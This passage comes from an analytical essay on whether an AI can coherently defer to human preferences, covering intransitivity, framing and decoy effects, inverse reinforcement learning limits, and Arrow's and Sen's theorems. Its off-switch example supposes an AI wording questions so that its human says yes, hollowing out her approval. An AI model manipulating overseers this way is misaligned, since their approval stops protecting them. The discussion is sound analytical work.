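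Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. A model that predicts intransitive choices fitted best for two-thirds of the participants their models made predictions about. They also report that earlier analyses of the replications found strong evidence against the inequality above for about a quarter of participants. However, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still calls violations rare and contested. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, tested 11 sets of three lotteries and reported cycles. A later reanalysis that allowed for errors found significant violations in only four of the sets, and those violations were small.

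### Using response times

Choices alone may not be enough to tell whether someone's preferences really cycle or some of their choices are mistakes, so the working paper *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses how long people take to choose. People generally choose faster and make fewer errors when they have a stronger preference. If someone usually picks x over y but sometimes picks y, and the picks of y are slow, those picks are probably mistakes.

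The test makes this precise. Take all the occasions on which a person chose between x and y, and let S(x, t) be the share of them in which the person picked x within time t. The data reveal a preference for x over y if

S(x, t) ≥ S(y, t) at every time limit t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the person has chosen x within it at least as often as y.

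The adviser's choices show how the test distinguishes a changing ranking from a cycle. On two days out of three, she prefers the alumni center to the library, and the two are adjacent in her ranking. On the third day, she ranks the library first and the alumni center last, so she should choose quickly. Her less frequent choice, the library, is therefore the faster one. The inequality fails at short time limits, and the test doesn't report a cycle.

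Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing data sets on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. In the second, one participant's most frequent choices among three gambles formed a cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but response times did not confirm the last preference. Another participant's cycle had majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the test confirmed all three preferences. For the average participant, the test could establish every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first data set and 54% in the second. Of the cases it could settle, 19% in the first and 14% in the second were real cycles. The most common cycles resembled Tversky's, in which people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the total change when they faced it all at once.

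Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' claim that no model of transitive preferences plus noise can explain these cycles holds only for models in which people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If the adviser took equally long over every decision, the time limits would make no difference, and the test would only compare how often she chose each option. It would then show a cycle, even though she has a consistent ranking every day. There is a lot of experimental evidence that people do choose faster when their preference is stronger.

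So some people probably have circular preferences, at least among gambles that researchers designed to produce them. These experiments are weak evidence of how often people have circular preferences about more important things, such as where to live.

### The same options in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group of 155 had the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

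Nobody in the experiment answered both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50% of people would choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

The effect has replicated, though at a smaller size. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. This corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points instead of 50. David Mandel objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so that the two versions describe different options. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect after adding the word "exactly".

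For an AI, a person like this is harder to defer to than the pizza owner. Let x be the sure programme and y the risky one. Under the first frame the person prefers x to y, and under the second they prefer y to x. If the AI ranks the programmes themselves, whatever their description, pairwise deference to both answers requires

x ≻ₐ y and y ≻ₐ x.

This is a cycle with only two steps. Giving up transitivity doesn't help the AI here, because strictly preferring x to y already means not regarding y as at least as good as x. An AI with circular preferences could match the pizza owner, but no AI can match both of these answers with one preference between the two programmes.

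When a person's preferences change with wording, the AI could keep only those that hold under every wording, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. It could treat "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die" as different options, even though they describe the same outcome. Or it could follow the answer the person gave to the version they read.

### Whoever writes the question

An AI that follows a person's answer to the current wording gives power to whoever chooses the wording, even though this approach sounds the most deferential. An official who wants the sure programme can raise its support from 22% to 72% by describing it in terms of lives saved, without saying anything false.

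In the off-switch game, Robbie can be that official. The hotel booking was worth between −40 and +60 to Harriet, and asking her was worth 18, while booking at once was worth 10. Suppose there is a probability q that Harriet follows the wording of the question, whatever the booking is worth to her, and that Robbie words it so as to get a yes. Asking is then worth

18(1 − q) + 10q = 18 − 8q.

As q approaches 1, this falls to 10, the same as booking without asking. Harriet still approves each booking, but her approval no longer protects her from bad ones.

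Suppose the booking site writes the question instead of Robbie, and the booking's value is between −60 and +40. For that range, asking Harriet was worth 8 and booking at once was worth −10, so asking is now worth 8(1 − q) − 10q, or 8 − 18q. Once q passes about 0.44, Robbie does better to skip the booking than to act on her answer. Based on the original disease experiment, q would be 0.5 or more for a person picked at random, though Harriet may be harder to sway about hotels than about a disease she has never heard of.

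Robbie wants what is best for Harriet, so it has a reason to find a wording that reveals what the booking is worth to her. The game assumes that this value exists. But if Harriet says yes to one fair description and no to another, and nothing else about her favours either answer, there is no such value for Robbie to find. Robbie can't stay neutral either, because it has to describe the hotel somehow.

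### Adding an option nobody wants

A preference between two options can also depend on what else is offered. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered one group $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. The inferior pen acts as a decoy. The Cross pen is clearly better than it, and this seems to make the Cross pen more attractive relative to the cash.

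With only slightly more than 100 people in each group, a ten-point difference could easily be luck. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had already reported similar effects across several kinds of product in 1982, and many others followed, but attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect appeared when people compared numbers in a table, but largely disappeared when they saw pictures or experienced the products. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only under certain conditions. For example, people have to notice that it is inferior and not already strongly prefer one of the other two options. Decoys are therefore less dependable than wording at changing people's choices, but they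 create a separate problem for the AI.

Given two options at a time, a person the decoy does affect might prefer the cash to the Cross pen, and either of those to the inferior pen. These preferences don't cycle, so an AI can satisfy pairwise deference by ranking the cash first, the Cross pen second and the inferior pen last. But when all three are available, the same person would prefer the Cross pen to both of the others. No coherent ordering can then satisfy top-choice deference, which requires the AI to prefer the cash to the Cross pen because of the menu of two, and the Cross pen to the cash because of the menu of three.

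Once preferences depend on the menu, top-choice deference is harder to satisfy than pairwise deference. A coherent AI can avoid the conflict by deferring only to preferences between two options at a time, but it would hand over the cash when the person wanted the pen. If the AI instead follows the favourite on each menu, a shop that wants to sell the Cross pen can put a worse pen beside it. A shopping assistant that draws up its own shortlist can influence the choice in the same way.

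### Cycles that may be reasonable

Tversky's students thought their preferences were transitive, so an AI that removed the cycles might be doing what they wanted. But some philosophers think a person can have circular preferences without making any mistake.

Warren Quinn gave the best-known example in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can leave it alone or turn it up by one and get $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the higher setting and the money. At 1,000 he would be in such agony that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. His preferences run 1,000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 1,000.

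An AI that operated the dial and followed his preference each week would take him all the way to 1,000. Quinn advises picking a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. If the man picked 15, an AI helping him keep to that plan would have to refuse when he asked for 16, even though he does prefer 16 to 15 and isn't confused about either setting.

One reply is that some of his preferences are mistaken. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that even if he can't distinguish neighbouring settings in a single comparison, differences would have to show up in his reports of pain over many trials. On this view, each extra step adds a little pain that he overlooks. Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing $11 × n². At setting 1,000, it is as bad as losing $11 million, which is more than he has earned. Moving from n to n + 1 adds pain equivalent to losing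 $11 × (2n + 1), which exceeds the $10,000 he is paid for the step from n = 455 onwards. So he should stop at 455, even though each later step would still seem worth taking to him.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin go further and claim that "better than" itself may not be transitive. In Temkin's version, two years of excruciating torture are better than a much longer period of slightly less intense pain. That longer period is better than a far longer one of still milder pain, and so on, until the pain is something like an occasional mosquito bite over an immensely long life. Each step seems right, but almost anyone would choose the mosquito bites over the torture.

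If Rachels and Temkin are right, correcting all of a person's errors could leave the cycle in place, because each option in it really would be better than the one before. John Broome thinks this is impossible because transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore attribute the intuitions behind the cycle to a mental shortcut. People often ignore a dimension on which two options are similar, so they overlook a small drop in intensity and attend only to the longer duration. They stop doing this when the options are far apart on both dimensions. Tversky's students made the same switch with prizes and probabilities, which makes it more plausible that the philosophers' cycles come from a shortcut too. But this explanation doesn't settle which step in the series is wrong, and an AI would need to know that to defer to a person's considered view.

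### Describing the options more finely

Broome also deals with apparent cycles by asking whether the options stay the same throughout. In his example, Maurice is planning a holiday and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

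Maurice's preferences aren't necessarily circular. Staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different options, he ranks four options from best to worst: staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering. An AI can adopt that ranking without contradicting anything he said.

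It is hard to decide how finely to distinguish options, because if any difference counts, every cycle disappears. For example, we could label each option with the menu it comes from, so that the pizza owner's "sausage when the alternative is plain" differs from "sausage when the alternative is pineapple". The three pizzas form three pairs, which gives six labelled options, each appearing in only one comparison. A cycle needs at least one option to appear in two comparisons, so no set of answers can produce one. The same is true of ten options, which form 45 pairs and 90 labelled options.

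This satisfies pairwise deference for any human, but the condition now barely constrains the AI. The owner's preference for sausage over plain determines only what the AI should serve from that exact menu, not from a menu of all three pizzas or even one with the same two pizzas and a different salad. The AI could learn the owner's answer for every menu that has already come up and still be free to serve anything from a new one. Labelling options by their wording removes the two-step cycle in the disease problem in the same way, but whoever writes the question can still sway the person's choice just as easily.

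Broome saw that if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, no preferences would violate transitivity. His rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but whether a leaflet reports survivors or deaths presumably isn't.

This keeps the condition meaningful, but the AI needs a view about which differences it is rational to care about. Suppose Harriet cares whether she turned down plain or pineapple before ending up with sausage pizza. If the AI decides that it isn't rational to care about this, it overrides her where it was supposed to defer. If it accepts whatever she says she cares about, she can explain away any cycle, and the condition again rules nothing out.

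### What behaviour cannot reveal

An AI cannot avoid these judgements by watching people closely, because it cannot work out from observation alone what they want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which addresses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

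They split a person into two parts. A reward function R says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation, so that

p(R) = π.

The AI knows π perfectly and wants to find R. But for any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy from it. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Three extreme explanations fit anybody's behaviour:

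- The person is perfectly rational and values exactly the actions that they take.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always doing the opposite of what they want, and hates every action that they take.
- The person wants nothing, and acts as they do for no reason.

The first explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person chooses in each situation and 0 to everything else. This works like labelling every pizza with its menu, and the AI learns just as little from it about what the owner would like in a new situation. The pizza owner's behaviour also fits more ordinary explanations, in which one of the three choices was a mistake, but gives no reason to prefer them.

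Choosing the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour can lead to a large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the largest possible loss. Further observation can't rule out these reward functions, because they all fit the behaviour.

The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each extreme explanation can be built from the policy with only a few short instructions, so the extreme explanations are among the simplest available. They prove this part, assuming a programming language in which those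 instructions are short.

It is a conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complicated, though there are good reasons to believe it. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. But one troubling result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If both the reward function and the planner's response to it are reversed in the best possible explanation of a person, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost equally simple, but it implies that the person wants the opposite. An AI guided only by behaviour and simplicity could not tell whether to help someone get what they seem to want or to prevent it.

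People can tell each other's preferences from their mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they don't get from observation alone. An AI would need some of these too. It could ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but the answers can also depend on framing. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with the order of the questions. Other people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

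Preferences that change with wording also affect any attempt to forbid manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong suggest that an AI manipulates someone when it steers them into situations where their choices serve their reward function badly. We can tell whether this description fits an official who describes a programme in terms of lives saved only if we already know which programme people really want.

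Later researchers have mostly studied how much an AI can learn once it makes some assumption about human error. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They had to assume either that the person was close to rational or that the AI already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and they had mixed success in small simulated worlds. In *Human Irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about their goals than a rational person's if the AI models the irrationality correctly, but that the AI can learn much less if its model is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how wrong the standard models of behaviour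 can be before they lead to faulty conclusions, and showed that an error about how heavily someone discounts the future can be enough.

Using response times also requires an assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can infer more than they could from choices alone because they assume that people choose faster when they have stronger preferences. This assumption describes how people turn what they want into what they do, so it is part of the planner. It is much more modest than assuming perfect rationality, and decades of experiments support it. But the researchers who ran those experiments had to judge which choices were easy or correct, and nobody can check such judgments independently for preferences, as they can for the length of a line.

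## Many people who disagree, and Arrow's theorem

An AI that serves many people has to decide what to do when they disagree. This is hard even if it knows exactly what everyone prefers and each person's preferences form a coherent ordering.

### Unanimity and majority deference

An AI satisfies unanimity deference if it prefers x to y whenever every person does. It satisfies majority deference if it prefers x to y whenever more people prefer x to y than y to x. Majority deference is stricter, because any preference everyone shares is also a majority preference.

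The earlier example of 100 people and three policies shows that a coherent AI can't always satisfy majority deference. In that example, 45 people rank the policies A, B, C, 20 rank them B, C, A, and 35 rank them C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

A coherent AI can always satisfy unanimity deference towards consistent people. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone prefers x to z, so unanimous preferences can't form a cycle and, by Szpilrajn's theorem, they can be extended to a full ranking. But the condition rarely applies, because it doesn't constrain how the AI ranks a pair of options if even one person disagrees. The 100 people don't all agree about any pair of policies, so unanimity deference allows every ranking of the three policies.

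Deferring to the majority can also go wrong when its preferences contain no cycle. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, describes one that always picks the option a majority prefers to every other. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49%. The AI would then hurt them as much as it could. In ordinary politics, the majority wouldn't risk a civil war over such a mild preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

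### What Arrow proved

An AI's designers usually have to choose how it will combine people's preferences before they know what those preferences are, so they need an aggregation rule that gives the AI a ranking for each combination of individual rankings. Kenneth Arrow asked which rules meet five conditions. The list below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with the AI's ranking as the output.

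- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works for every combination of coherent orderings that people might have.
- **Coherent output:** The AI's ranking is always complete and transitive, with ties allowed.
- **Unanimity:** If everyone prefers x to y, so does the AI.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** If each person compares x and y in the same way in two combinations, the AI also ranks x and y in the same way in both.
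- **No dictator:** There is no person whose strict preferences the AI always shares, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Under Arrow's theorem, the AI can still find a coherent ordering for the 100 people, such as A, B, C. The difficulty is finding a rule whose answers are consistent with each other across all the combinations of individual orderings that might arise. With three options, each person has 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so even three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations.

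### How one person ends up in charge

Suppose that Robbie the robot uses a rule that meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a four-step proof that the rule has a dictator.

1. If everyone ranks B either first or last, Robbie must rank B first or last too. Suppose instead that Robbie ranks some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as another option C. Now let everyone move C above A. B is at the top or bottom of each person's ranking, so they can do this without changing how they compare B with A or C. By independence, Robbie still ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. By transitivity, it ranks A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires Robbie to prefer C to A, which is a contradiction.
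2. Start with everyone ranking B last, so that Robbie ranks B last by unanimity. Then let one person after another move B to the top. Once everyone has done so, Robbie must rank B first. By step 1, B can never be in the middle of Robbie's ranking, so it jumps from bottom to top when one particular person moves it. Call her Harriet.
3. Harriet decides how Robbie ranks A and C. Suppose she ranks A first, B second and C third. The people who moved B before she did rank it first, those after her rank it last, and they all rank A and C however they like. Everyone compares A with B as they did just before Harriet's move, when Robbie ranked B last, so Robbie prefers A to B. Everyone compares B with C as they did just after her move, when Robbie ranked B first, so Robbie prefers B to C. By transitivity, Robbie prefers A to C. By independence, it doesn't matter where people put B, so Robbie prefers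 A to C whenever Harriet does.
4. Harriet also decides the pairs that include B. Repeating the argument with C in B's place shows that somebody decides how Robbie ranks A and B. In step 2, Robbie's ranking of A and B changed when only Harriet had changed hers, so that person is Harriet. Putting A in B's place covers B and C.

Suppose we apply majority rule to three people in step 3. Harriet ranks the options A, B, C, the person before her ranks them B, C, A, and the person after her ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Robbie can avoid the cycle by preferring A to C, but then Harriet has overruled both of the others.

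### Fewer options or more similar people

The theorem applies only when there are at least three options. With two, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. If Robbie settled the 100 people's choice through a series of two-option votes, whoever set the order of the votes would choose the policy. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B.

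Dropping the unrestricted domain condition is more promising. Arrow included it so that the rule would work without knowing anything about people's tastes in advance, but designers often know something about them. Suppose people are choosing how cautious an AI should be in answering medical questions: strict, moderate or permissive. Someone who wants it to be permissive will probably prefer moderate to strict. Preferences like these are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

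In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority rule gives a coherent ordering if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line. The median person's favourite ranks first. It beats any option to its left because the median person and everyone whose favourite is further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. In the same way, it beats any option to its right.

The 100 people don't fit this pattern. When three policies lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But 45 people rank C last, 35 rank B last and 20 rank A last, so no policy can be the middle one. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) makes the same point about the three-person cycle.

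With an even number of people, ties can break transitivity even when preferences are single-peaked. Adding Hervé Moulin's "phantom" voter, who has a fixed ranking along the same line, solves this. But in an AI, the developer would presumably choose the phantom's ranking, and so would have the deciding vote whenever people were evenly split.

Knowing something about people's preferences doesn't always prevent cycles. Suppose Robbie has 100 hours of computing time to divide among three users, and knows that each cares only about getting as much as possible. It considers giving them 60, 40 and 0 hours, or 0, 60 and 40, or 40, 0 and 60. Two users prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. For any other division, a majority will also prefer some alternative, because two users always gain if hours are taken from the third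 and shared between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Christian List and colleagues that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. When it doesn't, an AI that relies on single-peaked preferences has no coherent ranking to follow.

### How often majorities cycle

In a 2014 review, Adrian van Deemen counted 25 majority cycles in 265 elections covered by 37 studies, or 9.4%. That rate may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found cycles in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests that they extracted from real ranked ballots. In similar contests built from American surveys between 1970 and 2004, the figure was 0.4%.

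Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined 10,354 non-political polls. Among those with at least 10 votes, 17% had a cycle, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100 votes and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

These figures suggest that an AI could simply follow the majority and use some other rule in the rare cases where the majority's preferences cycle. This policy violates one of Arrow's conditions, but that may not matter much if cycles hardly ever occur.

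Elections have few candidates, while an AI often has a huge number of options. If a large group of people ranked options at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of possible responses from a language model as effectively unbounded.

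The number of options alone exaggerates the problem, because people don't rank options at random and many of those responses are rewordings of one another. The number of ways the options can differ matters more. In 1976 Richard McKelvey showed that when policies vary along two or more dimensions and each person prefers policies closer to their own ideal, there is usually a chain of majority votes from any policy to any other. The rarity of cycles is therefore reassuring when an AI helps a large group choose among a few familiar options, but much less so when it designs a tax system or divides up resources.

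### Using more information about preferences

Independence requires Robbie to ignore how people rank A and C relative to B when it compares A with C. But those rankings may be useful, because someone who ranks B between A and C may care more about the difference between A and C than someone who ranks them next to each other.

The Borda count uses this information. With three options, each person gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. The 100 people give A 225 points, C 190 and B 185, so Robbie gets the coherent ranking A, C, B. Under idealised conditions, reward models already rank outputs in the same order as a Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

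This ranking goes against the 55 people who prefer C to A and the 65 who prefer B to C, whereas A, B, C would go against only the 55. It is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a developer who favours C adds policy D, a slightly worse copy that everyone ranks directly below C. With four options, the points run from 4 to 1:

| Policy | Points before D | Points after D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 270 |
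| B | 185 | 250 |
| C | 190 | 290 |
| D | – | 190 |

C is now first, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. D works like the inferior pen in the decoy experiment, except that it changes the group's ranking of the other options without changing any person's.

People can manipulate the count too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three people rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the one person who favours A moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9. Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that voting rules without it are open to gross manipulation.

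There is also a moral reason to drop independence. Mark Fleurbaey imagines dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. It seems to count in favour of a division if neither would rather have the other's share. To check this, Robbie has to know what they think of the division in which they swap shares. Under independence, Robbie can't use this information when it compares two other divisions.

Another way to get more information is to ask people for grades instead of rankings. Robbie can then rank each policy by its median grade. In this example, three people grade the policies on a scale of excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible:

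| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Good | Good |
| B | Acceptable | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable |
| C | Terrible | Poor | Excellent | Poor |

Their rankings form a majority cycle, but the medians give the coherent ranking A, B, C. Ranking by the median meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated in terms of grades, when the number of people is odd and at least three. Robbie's comparison of A with C depends only on the grades for A and C. Late in his life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover grades.

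The method assumes that people mean the same thing by each grade. Suppose person 3 grades more harshly and calls C acceptable, A poor and B terrible. This person's ranking hasn't changed, but the medians are now acceptable for B and poor for both A and C, so B wins. If grading standards can vary freely from person to person, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

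Adding up utilities raises the same problem. Suppose the 45 people who prefer A to C would each gain 10 units from A, and the 55 who prefer C would each gain 1 unit from C. Robbie should choose A, by 450 to 55. But if we multiply all the utilities of the 55 by 10, the numbers still describe the same preferences, even over gambles, and Robbie should now choose C, by 550 to 450. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. Robbie also needs a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

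One proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they have the same variance across all the options. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that this could give one unusual person control of a powerful AI. Suppose there are N options, and Bob gives a utility of 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. Everyone else gives 1 to half of the options and 0 to the other half. The standard deviation is about 1/√N for Bob and 1/2 for each of the others. After rescaling, Bob's favourite is worth about √N more to him than any other option, while everyone else's best and worst options differ by only 2. Bob can therefore outvote 8 billion people once √N is greater than 16 billion, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An AI that could rearrange the world freely would have far more options than that.

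*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adds up utilities but also shows how to limit the harm to any individual or group. In its model, the more reliably someone chooses x over y, the larger the difference in utility between the two for that person. This gives everyone's utilities a scale, but comparing them between people is fair only if those who care equally about a choice are also equally consistent. Otherwise, a careful person who always gives the same answer to the same question would count for more than a distracted person who cares just as much.

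### Weakening coherence

An AI that copies one person's ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. This is fine for a personal assistant with one user. The word "dictator" can exaggerate a person's power, since in Arrow's sense it only means that the group always shares the person's strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee member, Zelig, who adopts the opinions of whoever is sitting closest to him. On a committee of three, he is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator even though he only copies his neighbor. But when people can have any combination of preferences, the group must share a dictator's strict preferences even if everyone else disagrees, which is hard to defend in an AI that serves a large group.

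That leaves the requirement that the output be coherent. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to be rational the way a person is. We could relax the requirement so that only Robbie's strict preferences must be transitive and its indifference can be intransitive, as Harriet's was between hotels with similar prices.

In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) proves that the remaining conditions then produce a "liberum veto oligarchy", a group of people whose unanimous preferences Robbie always shares. If any two of these oligarchs disagree about a pair of options, Robbie is indifferent between those options. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If everyone is an oligarch, no one has special power, but Robbie is indifferent among all three policies in the example of the 100 people. With millions of people, Robbie would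 have hardly any preferences.

Even this escape works only if Robbie's indifference can take unusual forms. Harriet's indifference had a fixed threshold of £5, and economists call a ranking like hers a semiorder. Blair and Pollak show in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that there must again be a dictator if Robbie's ranking has to be a semiorder. With four options, we can see why an oligarchy can't have two members. Suppose both prefer A to B and B to C, but one ranks D first and the other ranks it last. Robbie also prefers A to B and B to C, so A and C must be more than two thresholds apart. But because the members disagree about D, Robbie is indifferent between D and each of the other options. D would then have to be within one threshold of both A and C, which is impossible if they are more than two thresholds apart.

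Robbie could go further and require only that its strict preferences contain no cycle, which still lets it choose from any finite menu. In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that this doesn't help much if the rule is also positively responsive. Under such a rule, if Robbie ranks x at least as high as y, and then somebody shifts towards x and nobody shifts towards y, Robbie must strictly prefer x. If there are at least four people and three options, and Arrow's domain, unanimity and independence conditions hold, then some person has a veto, meaning that Robbie can never prefer y to x when that person prefers x to y.

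A rule that requires a large majority avoids the veto by giving up positive responsiveness. Suppose Robbie prefers x to y if more than two-thirds of people do, and is otherwise indifferent. With three options, Robbie's preferences can't form a cycle. More than two-thirds of people would have to support each step of the cycle, so fewer than a third would not support it. At least one person would then support all three steps, which no consistent person does. For the 100 people, Robbie prefers A to B because 80 of them do, and is indifferent between C and each of the others. It can choose either A or C.

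This works well for a few options, but the threshold has to rise as options are added. To rule out every cycle among m options, Robbie needs more than (m − 1)/m of people to support each strict preference. With 10 options, more than 90 of the 100 people must agree. With 100 options, all 100 people must agree, so any one of them can veto a strict preference.

### Private matters

Unanimity seems the hardest of Arrow's conditions to give up. Without it, an AI could always rank the policies A, B, C, whatever anyone wanted, and still meet the other four. But there are reasons to limit unanimity. One is that people can agree on a preference while holding contradictory beliefs about the facts. Another is that deferring to everyone's shared preferences can conflict with deferring to each person about their own life, as Sen showed in 1970.

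Suppose that Petra and Leo share an AI that can tell crude jokes to one of them or to neither. Petra dislikes such jokes, but she would rather hear them herself than have Leo's bad taste encouraged. Leo enjoys them, but he would most like Petra to hear them, because he thinks she needs to loosen up. Their rankings are:

- **Petra:** neither, Petra only, Leo only.
- **Leo:** Petra only, Leo only, neither.

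Whether Petra hears jokes when Leo doesn't seems to be her business, so the AI should prefer "neither" to "Petra only". In the same way, Leo's preference should decide between "Leo only" and "neither", so the AI should prefer "Leo only". But both of them prefer "Petra only" to "Leo only". Deferring to each about private matters and to both when they agree therefore gives the AI a cycle:

Petra only ≻ Leo only ≻ neither ≻ Petra only.

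Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, satisfy unanimity, and give each of at least two people the final say over a private pair of options. His theorem doesn't assume independence or full transitivity, and it applies even if we require only that the AI always have an acceptable choice.

In practice, the AI would probably let each person control their own settings. Leo would turn the jokes on and Petra would leave them off, resulting in "Leo only", which both like less than "Petra only". This outcome seems acceptable because their agreement depends on each wanting to interfere with what the other hears. The AI could ignore meddlesome preferences, but it would then have to judge which ones are meddlesome. If Leo objected to Petra's jokes because he could hear them through the wall, his preference would deserve more weight.

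*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that each person should have meaningful influence over the preferences a powerful AI adopts about them. Sen's result is a reason to expect this to conflict with doing what the group wants, because giving even two people control over one private matter each can mean rejecting an option that everyone prefers to the one chosen.

### Do the theorems limit AI alignment?

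In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI democratically, and that aligning an AI with everyone through RLHF is impossible.

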